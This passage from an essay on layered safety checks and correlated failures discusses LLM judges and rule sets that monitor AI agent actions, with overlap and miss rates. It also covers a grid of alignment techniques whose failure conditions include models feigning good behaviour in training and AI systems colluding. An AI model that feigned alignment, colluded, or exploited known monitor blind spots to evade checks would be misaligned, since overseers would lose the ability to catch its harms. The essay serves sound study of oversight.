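Yang's preprint of October 2026 measured stacks of that kind directly, using 1,119 agent actions, including 560 dangerous ones labeled "block". The rule set had 174 text patterns. Three of the four main judges were Claude models from Anthropic (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Each check could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. Allowing and warning both counted as misses, and in the table below a review counts as a catch.

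| Pair of checks | Each misses alone | Both miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5%, 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Sonnet and Opus | 17.0%, 10.5% | 1.8% | 8.8% |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Haiku | 13.4%, 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Rules and Sonnet | 13.4%, 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 actions, and 29 of these were the same, so each model missed 49% of the actions the other missed. The rule set missed only 12% of the actions Opus missed, slightly below its usual rate. Someone choosing a partner for Opus by individual miss rates would have picked Haiku over the rule set and let through four times as many dangerous actions.

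Using judges from different vendors added little independence. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 were equivalent to 1.4 to 1.6 independent checks, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for two Claude models, but the gap halved when reviews no longer counted as catches. Yang then added a judge from another vendor, DeepSeek, with better records of how it was run. Pairing it with the other judges gave 1.3 to 1.4. Pairing the rules with one of the four main judges gave 1.8 to 2.1.

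Together, the three Claude judges failed to stop 32 of the 560 dangerous actions, if a review counts as a failure. The next table shows the new catches from adding a fourth check.

| Fourth check | Misses alone | New catches | Still missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 13 | 19 |
| Rule set | 13.9% | 28 | 4 |
| Rule set with extra rules | 11.1% | 28 | 4 |
| Crude list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 30 |

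GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the four candidates but produced fewer than half as many new catches as the rule set. The extra rules, which cover cloud services, cut the rule set's own misses by a fifth but added nothing to the stack, because every judge had already caught nearly all the actions they newly caught. A team that tested only its rules would have reported a clear improvement in safety, even though the stack as a whole was no safer. Yang warns against concluding that better rules are always redundant, since this was one set of extra rules and fewer than 20 newly caught actions.

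Whether GPT-5.5 or the rules are the better addition depends on what happens to actions sent for human review. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, far more than any other judge. If actions sent for review count as caught, the three Claude judges miss 26, of which GPT-5.5 catches 21 and the rules catch 22, so the two are almost equally useful. This is the right way to count if a competent person will examine each action. If nobody will, or if the reviewer approves everything, adding the rules helps much more than adding GPT-5.5. Yang had no data on human reviewers and reported both counts.

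### How far Yang's results carry

Yang, the paper's only author, also wrote the reports that introduced the rule set and most of the test cases. Developers had used 300 of the 1,119 actions to tune the rules. Another 630 came from the project's own team, who added a rule whenever one of these cases exposed a gap, so the rules missed only about 6% of the dangerous actions in these two groups. They missed 52.9% of those in the remaining 189, which covered areas the rules were not written for. Even if its errors are independent of a judge's, this rule set would let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge missed when the actions are unfamiliar.

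A trial on another team's cases gave a weaker result. Yang ran the rules and the Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code, and every check missed most of them. On the scale where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Pairs that included the rules scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on the main cases. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other, but they were far from independent.

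Yang notes that even the main result doesn't establish independence. The standard, set beforehand, was that a miss by one check should change the odds of a miss by the other by no more than a factor of two. None of the four pairings of rules with a judge met it, mostly because there were too few joint misses to tell. A looser standard was useless because a pair of judges that plainly shared errors also met it.

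The actions also came from a fixed list, and nobody was trying to get past the checks. Someone who knows the rules can get around them, so the figures apply better to errors and accidents than to deliberate attacks.

Yang's records show that such measurements can quickly go out of date. In 50 of 112 batches meant for Claude Opus 5, the service used the older Opus 4.8 instead, and in 36 of these the only sign of the switch was a field that records which model answered. Miss rates also changed sharply between versions. Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the dangerous actions and Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, although Yang collected the two sets of answers under somewhat different conditions. The pattern across pairs was more stable. With the older versions, two judges still overlapped heavily, while a judge and the rules did not.

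The cause of the overlap remains unclear. Yang estimated that 32% to 62% of it came from actions that were hard for every judge, depending on the measure of difficulty. The rest may have come from shared training, but these data can't show that.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Yang could count joint misses because the dangerous actions were already listed. Nobody has such a list for the failures that worry AI safety researchers most, which involve systems more capable than today's. Dung and Mai therefore used reasoning to work through a grid much like the school kitchen's. Their grid covered alignment techniques, which train or design an AI system so that it doesn't cause harm. These techniques mostly prevent danger instead of catching it, so they aren't strictly checks, but relying on several at once raises the same question of whether they would fail together.

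The seven techniques are:

- *Human feedback:* people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.
- *AI feedback:* another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training:* a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
- *Debate:* two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
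- *Representation engineering:* researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as dishonesty, and alter them.
- *Scientist AI:* developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own.
- *Iterated amplification:* a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the combined result.

Dung and Mai asked whether each technique might fail under each of seven conditions.

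| Condition | May fail | Should hold | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, amplification | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, amplification | Scientist AI |
| A model learns early in training to feign good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Debate, Scientist AI | Amplification |
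| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Human feedback, representation engineering | Scientist AI, amplification |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, amplification | |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Representation engineering, Scientist AI, amplification | |
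| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | Scientist AI | |

"Unclear" includes three entries where the paper's table and text differ. According to the table, amplification should withstand both feigned good behaviour and collusion, but according to the text, it may not. The table leaves open how extreme abilities would affect Scientist AI, but the text counts them as a way for it to fail.

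Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already build models. But they share five of the seven weaknesses, so a developer that uses all three gets much less protection than it might expect from three layers. Scientist AI and amplification share fewer weaknesses with them, but they are expensive or likely to produce less capable systems, which a company racing its competitors may not accept. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In the table, those two clearly share only the last weakness, although nobody has yet shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model or that the two can be combined.

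The pair of techniques with the fewest shared weaknesses in the grid isn't necessarily the safest, because an entry under "may fail" means only that the chance of failure is more than negligible. Suppose two techniques share one weakness and the condition behind it has a 50% chance of arising. The grid would look the same whether that condition gives each technique an independent 10% chance of failing or makes both certain to fail, but the chance that both fail is 0.5% in the first case and 50% in the second.

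The choice of rows also affects the result. Dung and Mai picked seven conditions out of many, and splitting one in two would make the techniques that share it look more alike. They call the analysis exploratory and leave out monitoring and safety testing, which are closer to checks and might fail in other conditions. The grid is most useful for deciding what to study next, and the last row is a good place to start because six of the seven techniques depend on it.

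### One model as author, reviewer and tester

Software teams now use AI to write, review and test code. When models from one family do all three jobs, they may write a flawed pattern because it was common in their training data, pass it in review for the same reason, and generate no test that would expose it. Ghanem points out that hiring another company to do the review doesn't rule this out. Two companies can meet the IEEE standard's requirements for technical, managerial and financial independence and still license the same model.

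Ghanem suggests measuring the overlap with a ratio:

coincident-failure ratio = reviewer's miss rate on the writer's own flaws / reviewer's miss rate on flaws from elsewhere

If a reviewing model misses 20% of the flaws that people planted and 50% of the flaws that its sister model wrote, the ratio of the second miss rate to the first is 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that it catches both kinds equally well.

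Most test results give only the denominator of this fraction. In a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 artificial vulnerabilities. A miss rate of 14% is impressive, but we can't tell from it how well those systems would find flaws introduced by a model like the ones they use.

There is better evidence that models write the same flaws into code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security weaknesses, and each model made broadly the same errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of the students. They had the agents write 48 programs to the original missile-launch specification and ran them on a million random cases. The programs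 again shared many failures, often where the specification was hard or ambiguous.

But variety did help. A single program failed on an average of 387 cases, while groups of three with majority voting failed on 131, and many of the groups never failed. Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful in practice. That can be true even when the programs' failures overlap heavily, but the overlap means that multiplying the individual failure rates won't give the failure rate of the group.

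*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures the lost benefit by dividing the improvement from voting by the improvement that independent failures would have given. According to Ghanem's summary, the study covered 224 problems and twelve models, and groups of five programs achieved less than half of the expected improvement. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

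These experiments compare one writer with another. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet directly measured whether models that write, review and test the same code fail together across all three jobs, so the claim is still a hypothesis. Reviewing might differ enough from writing that a model catches many of its own mistakes. AI judges tend to favour answers from similar models, which suggests otherwise, but the judges studied were mostly marking answers to exam questions.

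Conventional tools, such as type checkers, mathematical proofs, and programs that feed in random inputs and check for crashes, do not depend on what a model learned from its training data. But each covers only certain flaws. A crash test, for example, won't detect that a program lets customers read each other's bills. These tools also compare the code with a stated requirement, so if the requirement is wrong, they will approve code that meets it, much as CrowdStrike's validator approved rules that matched a faulty definitions file.

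Somebody therefore has to check the requirement itself, and Ghanem gives that job to the people the system is for. A human reviewer may also catch code flaws that every model misses, but only if they examine the code before seeing the model's opinion. In one study that Ghanem cites, people who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one. In another, people relied on the AI less when they had to reach their own judgement before seeing its answer. Hospitals ask for the same order when they want an independent double-check.

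## Testing the stack as a whole

In Yang's study, every check judged every dangerous action, including those that another check had already stopped. Ordinary work rarely produces such complete records. An organisation that wants to know its joint miss rate usually has to create the dangerous cases itself and count how many get past every check.

### What ordinary logs leave out

Suppose the school logs every peanut dish that somebody stops, and after a few years the log lists 90 stopped by the cook and one by the teacher. The head teacher can't tell from this log whether the cook misses almost nothing, leaving the teacher little to find, or whether the cook let ten dishes through and the teacher missed nine of them.

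Those nine dishes would not appear in the log unless the child ate one, became ill, and somebody connected the illness with the meal. A success rate calculated from the log would be 91 out of 91. If harm develops slowly or out of sight, as when an intruder copies files, misses may go unrecorded for years.

The school also can't tell from the log how it would manage without the cook. The teacher never saw the 90 dishes the cook removed, so nobody knows how many of them she would have stopped.

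### Planting dangerous cases

A seeded error is a known, harmless error that a tester plants to see whether the checks find it. To test a whole stack this way:

1. List the dangers the stack is meant to stop, using the grid of shared causes as a guide, and prepare cases in roughly the proportions expected in real life.
2. Make each case harmless and keep the list of cases secret from the people doing the checks.
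3. Give every case to every check, even if another check has already caught it, and don't let any of them see the others' verdicts.
4. Record what each check did with each case, and follow every alarm to see whether somebody acted on it.
5. Divide the number of cases that every check missed by the total number of cases, which gives the joint miss rate.
6. Remove every seeded error afterwards.

In the kitchen, a tester could put peanut dishes on trays for a made-up pupil and take them away before anyone eats. If the cook stops one, the tester sends an identical dish on to the teacher.

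This arrangement measures how much the checks' weaknesses overlap, but not whether the teacher checks less carefully when she knows the cook has looked. The school should therefore also send some planted dishes through the kitchen in the normal way and count how many reach the table.

McConnell (1997) warned that software teams forget the last step, removing the seeded defects, or create new defects while doing it. He suggested planting only defects that take one or two added lines of code, which a programmer can safely delete.

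Making the cases realistic is harder, as the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has found. It uses undercover testers who try to carry imitation weapons and bombs past its screeners. Some testers come from headquarters and others from the local airport, and both use the same scenarios. In *Aviation Security* (2019), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two groups' results from about 15,600 tests. At passenger checkpoints, the local testers consistently recorded higher detection rates than the headquarters testers, and the gap was larger than TSA's quality standard allowed.

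GAO's staff saw some likely reasons when they watched the tests. At one airport, the local official in charge stood at the checkpoint while his testers went through. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. About 80 local teams bought some of the parts for their imitation bombs themselves, so some bombs may have been easier to spot than others.

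A separate TSA office has stricter rules. It picks airports at random, warns the airport's security director only just before starting, tests several checkpoints at once and leaves after one round, because word spreads. It also decides beforehand which results it will exclude, so nobody can drop an inconvenient one later. However, its officials told GAO that they generally don't test weaknesses they already understand. That makes sense for finding new problems, but a joint miss rate calculated from these tests would be too low.

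### New catches

A check's new catches are the dangerous cases that only it stops. Suppose the school plants 200 peanut dishes and runs every dish past the cook, the teacher and the test strip. All three miss the same four dishes, so the joint miss rate is 2%. Multiplying their separate miss rates would have given 0.24%.

| Check | Dishes missed | Miss rate | New catches | Joint miss rate without it |
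|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cook | 20 | 10% | 2 | 3% |
| Teacher | 24 | 12% | 1 | 2.5% |
| Test strip | 40 | 20% | 12 | 8% |

The strip has the highest miss rate, but it adds by far the most new catches. It finds 12 of the 16 dishes that both label readers missed, while the teacher finds only one that the cook and the strip missed.

A check's new catches measure what the school would lose by removing that check and keeping the others. Adding them up doesn't show what the school would lose by removing several checks at once. The cook and the teacher have three new catches between them, but without both of them, the strip alone would miss 40 dishes instead of four. Each reader has few new catches only because the other one is there.

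Small counts also give imprecise estimates. With four joint misses in 200 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Luck could easily explain why the cook made two new catches and the teacher only one, but the strip's lead is large enough that luck is an unlikely explanation.

### When an alarm counts as a catch

An alarm works only if somebody responds to it. Suppose the test strip only alerts the kitchen manager, who must remove the dish, and he overlooks three of the strip's 12 new catches. The stack then lets through seven dishes instead of four, and its joint miss rate is 3.5%.

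A check that refers cases to a person should therefore get credit only for the cases that person stops in time. If nobody has measured how often the reviewer does this, the tester should report two results, as Yang did, one that counts referrals as catches and one that doesn't.

The test should also give the reviewer a realistic workload by mixing the planted cases with the usual number of false alarms. A reviewer who handles five alerts carefully may approve everything when 500 arrive, most of them false.

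### Estimating what both checks missed

Sometimes there is no time to plant errors, but two people have already examined the same material. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a document, another finds 30, and 24 errors are on both lists. Together they have found 46 different errors (40 + 30 − 24). The capture-recapture method estimates the total number of errors in the document, including those both reviewers missed.

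The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40 errors, which is 60%. If she is equally good at finding the rest, her 30 errors are 60% of the total, so the total is 50:

estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50

Four errors therefore remain. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains that capture-recapture was originally used to estimate animal populations. Biologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in the next catch have marks.

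The method assumes that the two reviewers find errors independently. If they share blind spots, the estimate is too low. Suppose the document contains 80 errors, 40 easy and 40 hard. The first reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and the second finds 65%, but each finds only 10% of the hard ones. On average they find 40 and 30 errors, with about 24 in common, just as before. The formula again gives a total of about 50, which implies that about four errors remain, but the true number is about 34. Errors that neither reviewer could find would not affect the counts, however many there were.

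The school can see the same problem in its planted dishes, because it knows the true total is 200. The cook found 180 and the teacher found 176, with 172 in common. The formula gives 184, the number they found between them, which implies that none remain, but they both missed 16. The cook and the test strip found 145 dishes in common, and for them the formula gives 199. That implies about four remain, and the true figure is five. The method works much better for the pair with different weaknesses, but someone without planted cases may not know which kind of pair they have.

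Studies of software inspection have found this bias in practice. Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared the method's estimates with data from actual inspections in *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. Their later paper, *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000), recommended a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. They also tried to correct the estimates using the size of the errors in earlier inspections, but this approach had theoretical limitations, which their data confirmed.

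An estimate of remaining errors from two similar reviewers is therefore best treated as a minimum. A high estimate is a good reason to inspect again, but an estimate of zero may only mean that the reviewers found everything that people like them can find.

Testers can also estimate how many faults remain by planting known ones and seeing how many are found. Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a teaching page, gives an exercise in which testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 real ones. If they find real faults at the same rate, there were 219 / 0.73, or 300, real faults in total, so 81 remain. But if the planted faults were easier to find and the testers found only half the real ones, 219 remain. This is a particular problem late in a project, when the remaining real faults are those that every earlier check missed. A tester who could easily imagine such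 faults, in order to plant similar ones, would probably have found them already.

### How many cases a test needs

If a stack catches every planted case, its joint miss rate still might not be zero. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no joint miss in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest miss rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

95% upper limit ≈ 3/n

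*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons reading about operations with no reported complications. The rule works for more than about 30 cases. For a stack of checks, it gives the following sample sizes.

| To show a joint miss rate below | Cases needed with no joint miss | Cases needed with one joint miss |
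|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

People can't judge 30,000 cases overnight, as a program can. If the school planted one dish a week, to keep the staff from expecting them, 200 dishes would take about five years and 30,000 would take more than 750. Even professional testers use far smaller samples. GAO mentions 280 undercover tests with explosive devices in carry-on bags. If the screeners had found every device, the result would have shown only that they miss fewer than about 1 in 90.

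The cases must also differ from each other. If the school makes 30,000 dishes from 50 recipes and the checks treat every version of a recipe alike, the school has in effect tested 50 cases, and the upper limit is 6%. The result applies only to the stack as tested, so earlier clean results are weaker evidence once the school changes its procedures.

People can also misuse the limit by treating it as the most likely rate. After 300 clean cases the limit is 1%, but the true rate is probably lower. How much lower depends on what was believed before the test. After n clean cases, one common neutral starting assumption gives an expected rate of 1/(n + 2), or 0.33% here. Another gives 1/(2n + 2), or 0.17%, so an apparently technical choice halves the estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that neutral assumptions can conflict in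 this way, and that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when used in later calculations. They recommend using everything already known about the risk instead.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such upper limits makes the result even more pessimistic. That extra pessimism doesn't make it safe to test each check separately and multiply the limits, because multiplying them still assumes that the checks fail independently. Testing the checks together avoids this assumption.

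For rare catastrophes, the number of test cases required soon becomes impractical. Suppose an organisation faces one potentially catastrophic case every ten years and wants the chance of disaster to stay below one in a million per year. It needs a joint miss rate below 1 in 100,000, and therefore 300,000 test cases without a miss. Nobody can collect that many real examples of something that happens once a decade, so the testers have to invent nearly all of them.

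Their results then apply only to the kinds of case they thought of. Suppose a test shows that the stack misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 familiar cases, but 1% of real dangers are of a kind that nobody tested. If the stack misses half of those, roughly as Yang's rules did in unfamiliar areas, the overall joint miss rate is at least 0.5%, or 1 in 200. Testing another million familiar cases would not reveal this, so it would be more useful to test a few hundred cases that an outside team chose without knowing how the checks work.

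### Agreement that is too good to be true

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) showed that unanimous agreement can eventually reduce confidence if there is a small chance that all the judgements share a fault. People naturally become more confident with each check that approves the same thing.

Their main example is a police identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out the culprit. From earlier experiments, they estimate that a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and about 13% of the time if the suspect is innocent. They then suppose a 1% chance that the police have run the parade badly, for example by surrounding the suspect with people who look nothing like the witnesses' description. In that case, every witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

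Before the parade, guilt and innocence are equally likely. If n witnesses all pick the suspect, Bayes' rule gives:

probability of guilt = G / (G + I)

G = 0.99 × 0.52ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ

I = 0.99 × 0.133ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ

G is the chance of this result if the suspect is guilty, and I is the chance if the suspect is innocent. Both account for the possibility that the parade was fair and the possibility that it was biased. With three witnesses, G is 0.146 and I is 0.010, so the suspect is about 94% likely to be guilty. With ten, G is 0.0049 and I is 0.0035, so the likelihood of guilt is only 59%.

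| Witnesses who all pick the suspect | Probability of guilt if the parade is certainly fair | Probability of guilt with a 1% chance of bias |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 93.8% | 91.5% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 92.0% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.0% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 58.5% |

Ten witnesses will rarely all pick the suspect in a fair parade, even if the suspect is guilty, because each has a 48% chance of not doing so. They are much more likely to all pick the suspect in a biased parade. After ten identifications, the probability that the parade is biased has risen from 1% to about 83%, and a biased parade gives no information about guilt.

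One dissenting witness can therefore strengthen the case. With the same figures, if nine of ten witnesses pick the suspect, the probability of guilt is about 82%. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a rule in ancient Jewish law, under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges voted to convict. They acknowledge that the judges discussed cases together, so the model fits them only roughly.

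Confidence can fall in this way only if one fault can affect all the judgements, and if verdicts given under that fault provide little evidence about the truth. The fault must also make agreement more common than it would be among sound, correct judgements. If verdicts given under the fault still provide some evidence, confidence may fall for a while and then rise again as more verdicts arrive.

Many safety checks don't meet the condition about agreement, because they nearly always approve safe cases. Suppose each of several filters approves 99% of safe files and 10% of dangerous ones, with a 1% chance that a shared fault makes them all approve everything. If a file is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, it is 98.9% likely to be safe after three approvals, and still 98.9% after ten. The extra approvals hardly lower confidence, but they don't raise it either. Ten approvals from filters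 that could not share a fault would leave almost no doubt.

Unanimous approval is more likely to actually lower confidence when the checks usually object to something. If ten strict reviewers each return a long document without a single comment, they may all have received a blank file. Planting an error is a good way to test filters or reviewers, because catching it shows that they were not approving everything.

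Gunn and colleagues also describe a case in which hardware limits how much confidence repeated checks can give. Security software often checks whether a large number is prime by running the same test many times. Each run wrongly accepts a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 runs should reduce the chance of a wrong acceptance to about 3 in 10³⁹. But a stray memory error could make the program accept every number. They estimate the chance of this at 2.6 in 10 trillion for a program that stays in memory for a month. After about 21 runs, the memory error is the greater risk, so further runs add almost nothing. Using memory that corrects its own errors reduces the risk greatly.

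### Undercover tests at US airports

In 2015 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, sent auditors through airport checkpoints to test covertly how well body scanners, their software and the screeners identified and resolved possible threats. The software only draws a box on an outline of the passenger's body, so a screener has to resolve the alarm by finding out what is there. The inspector general withheld the results and the number of tests from the official summary, *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration’s Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (DHS OIG, 2015).

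The inspector general, John Roth, gave Congress more details in *TSA: Security Gaps* (Roth, 2015). His auditors tested eight airports and found consistently "disappointing and troubling" results. Equipment, procedures and people had all failed, and some layers of security were missing. He said the auditors had tested the checkpoint as a whole, not its separate steps. This makes the tests a good model for measuring a joint miss rate. However, they cover only the checkpoint, and many of TSA's 20 layers are elsewhere.

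For attackers who have to go through the checkpoint, the whole stack's miss rate can't be higher than the checkpoint's. If the checkpoint missed 60% of bombs, to take an invented figure, the stack would miss at most 60% of the bombs carried that way. The true figure could be 60% or 1%, depending on how many of the missed bombs the other layers would stop. This limit doesn't apply to attackers who avoid the checkpoint, and the inspector general's office also got disappointing results when it tested access to secure areas of airports in 2012.

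Such a test can't include some layers. Intelligence agencies, for example, try to uncover plots, and an auditor carrying an imitation bomb isn't part of one. Roth's examples show that these layers work only some of the time. Intelligence stopped a 2006 plan to use liquid explosives that screening could not detect, but 17 of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 were unknown to the agencies. The "shoe bomber" Richard Reid boarded his flight with explosives, but passengers and crew stopped him.

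Roth nevertheless said it would be misleading to imply that the tests did not accurately reflect "the effectiveness of the totality of aviation security". A checkpoint test can't show how well the whole stack works, but Roth had other reasons to doubt the wider stack. TSA had been sending some randomly chosen passengers through its faster lanes without assessing their risk, and the additional layers meant to compensate were often absent.

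John Pistole, a former head of TSA, had raised a different objection to undercover testing. According to ABC News, he told Congress that testers know TSA's procedures and can hide things in ways that even the best terrorists could not. If so, their results would make screening look less effective against real attackers than it is. Roth answered that his auditors had no special knowledge or training. This is a reasonable defence of the 2015 tests, although the auditors' office had produced more than 115 reports on TSA.

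A second round of tests in 2017 again found weaknesses in the screeners' performance and the equipment, according to DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA’s Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017). The detailed results of both rounds are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the checkpoint improved between them.

In July 2025, DHS began letting passengers keep their shoes on during security screening. It said this would not lower security, citing new technology and a "multi-layered security approach", according to WTOP News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its ‘shoes-on’ policy* (2026). A classified report on new undercover tests reportedly found that TSA's scanners could not screen shoes effectively. DHS could still be right if other layers would stop a bomb hidden in a shoe, but it can only know that by testing those layers on items the scanners miss.

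CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that DHS restricted a key finding about the scanners to 13 people, none of them in TSA's leadership, which had the power to fix the scanners. The inspector general asked DHS several times to lift the restriction. In March 2026, almost five months after his final report, TSA still had not told him whether it agreed with the findings or what it planned to do.

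## Signs that added checks are creating false confidence

When the Department of Homeland Security let passengers keep their shoes on, it justified the change by citing the other layers of security. The political scientist Scott Sagan had warned about that kind of reasoning two decades earlier in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure, a much stronger claim than that each added guard helps less than the one before.

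### When an extra check does harm of its own

A stack's total harm has two parts:

expected harm = dangerous cases × joint miss rate × harm per missed case + harm the checks cause

If an organisation adds a check and nothing else changes, the joint miss rate can't rise, because each dangerous case must now get past one more check. Total harm can rise only if the new check does damage of its own, makes the other checks worse, or leads the organisation to take on more dangerous cases. Sagan described all three and called them common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation, according to Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, which quotes his article at length.

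His example of common-mode error is the jet engine. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures would be of this kind. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, a study of redundancy in aviation, uses a milder example. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. If the aircraft can fly on one engine, then:

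chance of losing the aircraft = 1 − (1 − sf)ⁿ + [(1 − s)f]ⁿ

Here f is the chance that an engine fails, s is the share of failures that destroy the aircraft, and n is the number of engines. The table uses Downer's failure rate throughout.

| Engines | Lost if no failure is explosive | Lost if 10% are | Lost if 40% are |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1% | 2.8% | 8.2% |
| Three | 0.1% | 3.0% | 11.5% |
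| Four | 0.01% | 3.9% | 15.1% |

Two engines are safest in both of the last two columns. Boeing reached the same conclusion about its 777, using very different probabilities. For the gas alarms with a beta factor of 0.1, a third alarm was nearly useless but never made things worse. An extra engine can make things worse because each engine adds its own chance of disaster.

Most checks are more like the alarms. A teacher who reads a label twice may waste her time, but rereading it is unlikely to put peanut in the dish. One exception was at the Fermi nuclear reactor, where, according to Farnam Street, a safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009), a blog post named after Sagan's article, retells another of his cases. The US relied on a radar station at Thule, Greenland, to warn of Soviet missiles. The Air Force kept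 a B-52 bomber flying overhead so that, if the station went silent, the crew could say whether an attack had destroyed it or its communications had failed. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the station. If it had hit the station, commanders might have concluded that a nuclear attack had begun.

The danger with guards is that one of them may be working for the attackers. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how, when Indira Gandhi faced death threats in 1984, the Indian authorities deployed extra security staff at her residence but left Sikh bodyguards in her personal security unit after her crackdown on Sikh separatists. Two of those bodyguards killed her. The extra staff didn't cause her death, but they were there to protect her from outsiders, not from her own bodyguards.

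Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, replied to Sagan in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) accepts that more guards mean more possible traitors but argues that a larger force can also cope better with a traitor. If five guards are fighting three attackers and one guard changes sides, the rest are in serious trouble, but with 20 guards it should hardly matter. A larger force can also make sure that two people are always present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe.

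Bunn's numbers fit a gun battle better than a theft. A guard who gives away the site's layout does the same damage however many honest colleagues he has. The two-person rule is the better answer, but it works only if managers use the new guards to enforce it.

### How much shirking would it take?

Sagan illustrated social shirking with a model in which a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, effectiveness falls to zero. Bunn pointed out that small changes to these assumptions give very different results, and drew three other curves. The table gives approximate values for all four, assuming one successful guard is enough to stop an attack and guards succeed or fail independently.

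| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition multiplies by 0.85 | Each addition multiplies by 0.95 | Guards gain confidence in numbers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

In the last column, each guard becomes more effective as the force grows to ten. Bunn included this column because guards at some US nuclear plants had told interviewers that they were hopelessly outgunned and so would probably run from an attack, and that they expected their colleagues to run too. Such guards might fight if there were enough of them to win.

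Bunn thought the multiplying models were more plausible than Sagan's because many sites around the world use large guard forces. That isn't strong evidence, since Sagan's complaint was that people put too much trust in the number of guards. But it is hard to believe a model in which a sixth guard makes all the others useless.

Two guards would be worse than one who is 75% effective only if each fell below 50%. In the laboratory experiments on social loafing, effort dropped by about a quarter. A similar drop in effectiveness would leave each guard at 56% and the pair at 81%. That much shirking wastes much of the second guard's effort, but, as with paired checkers, it makes the site less secure only if the original guard was already very good.

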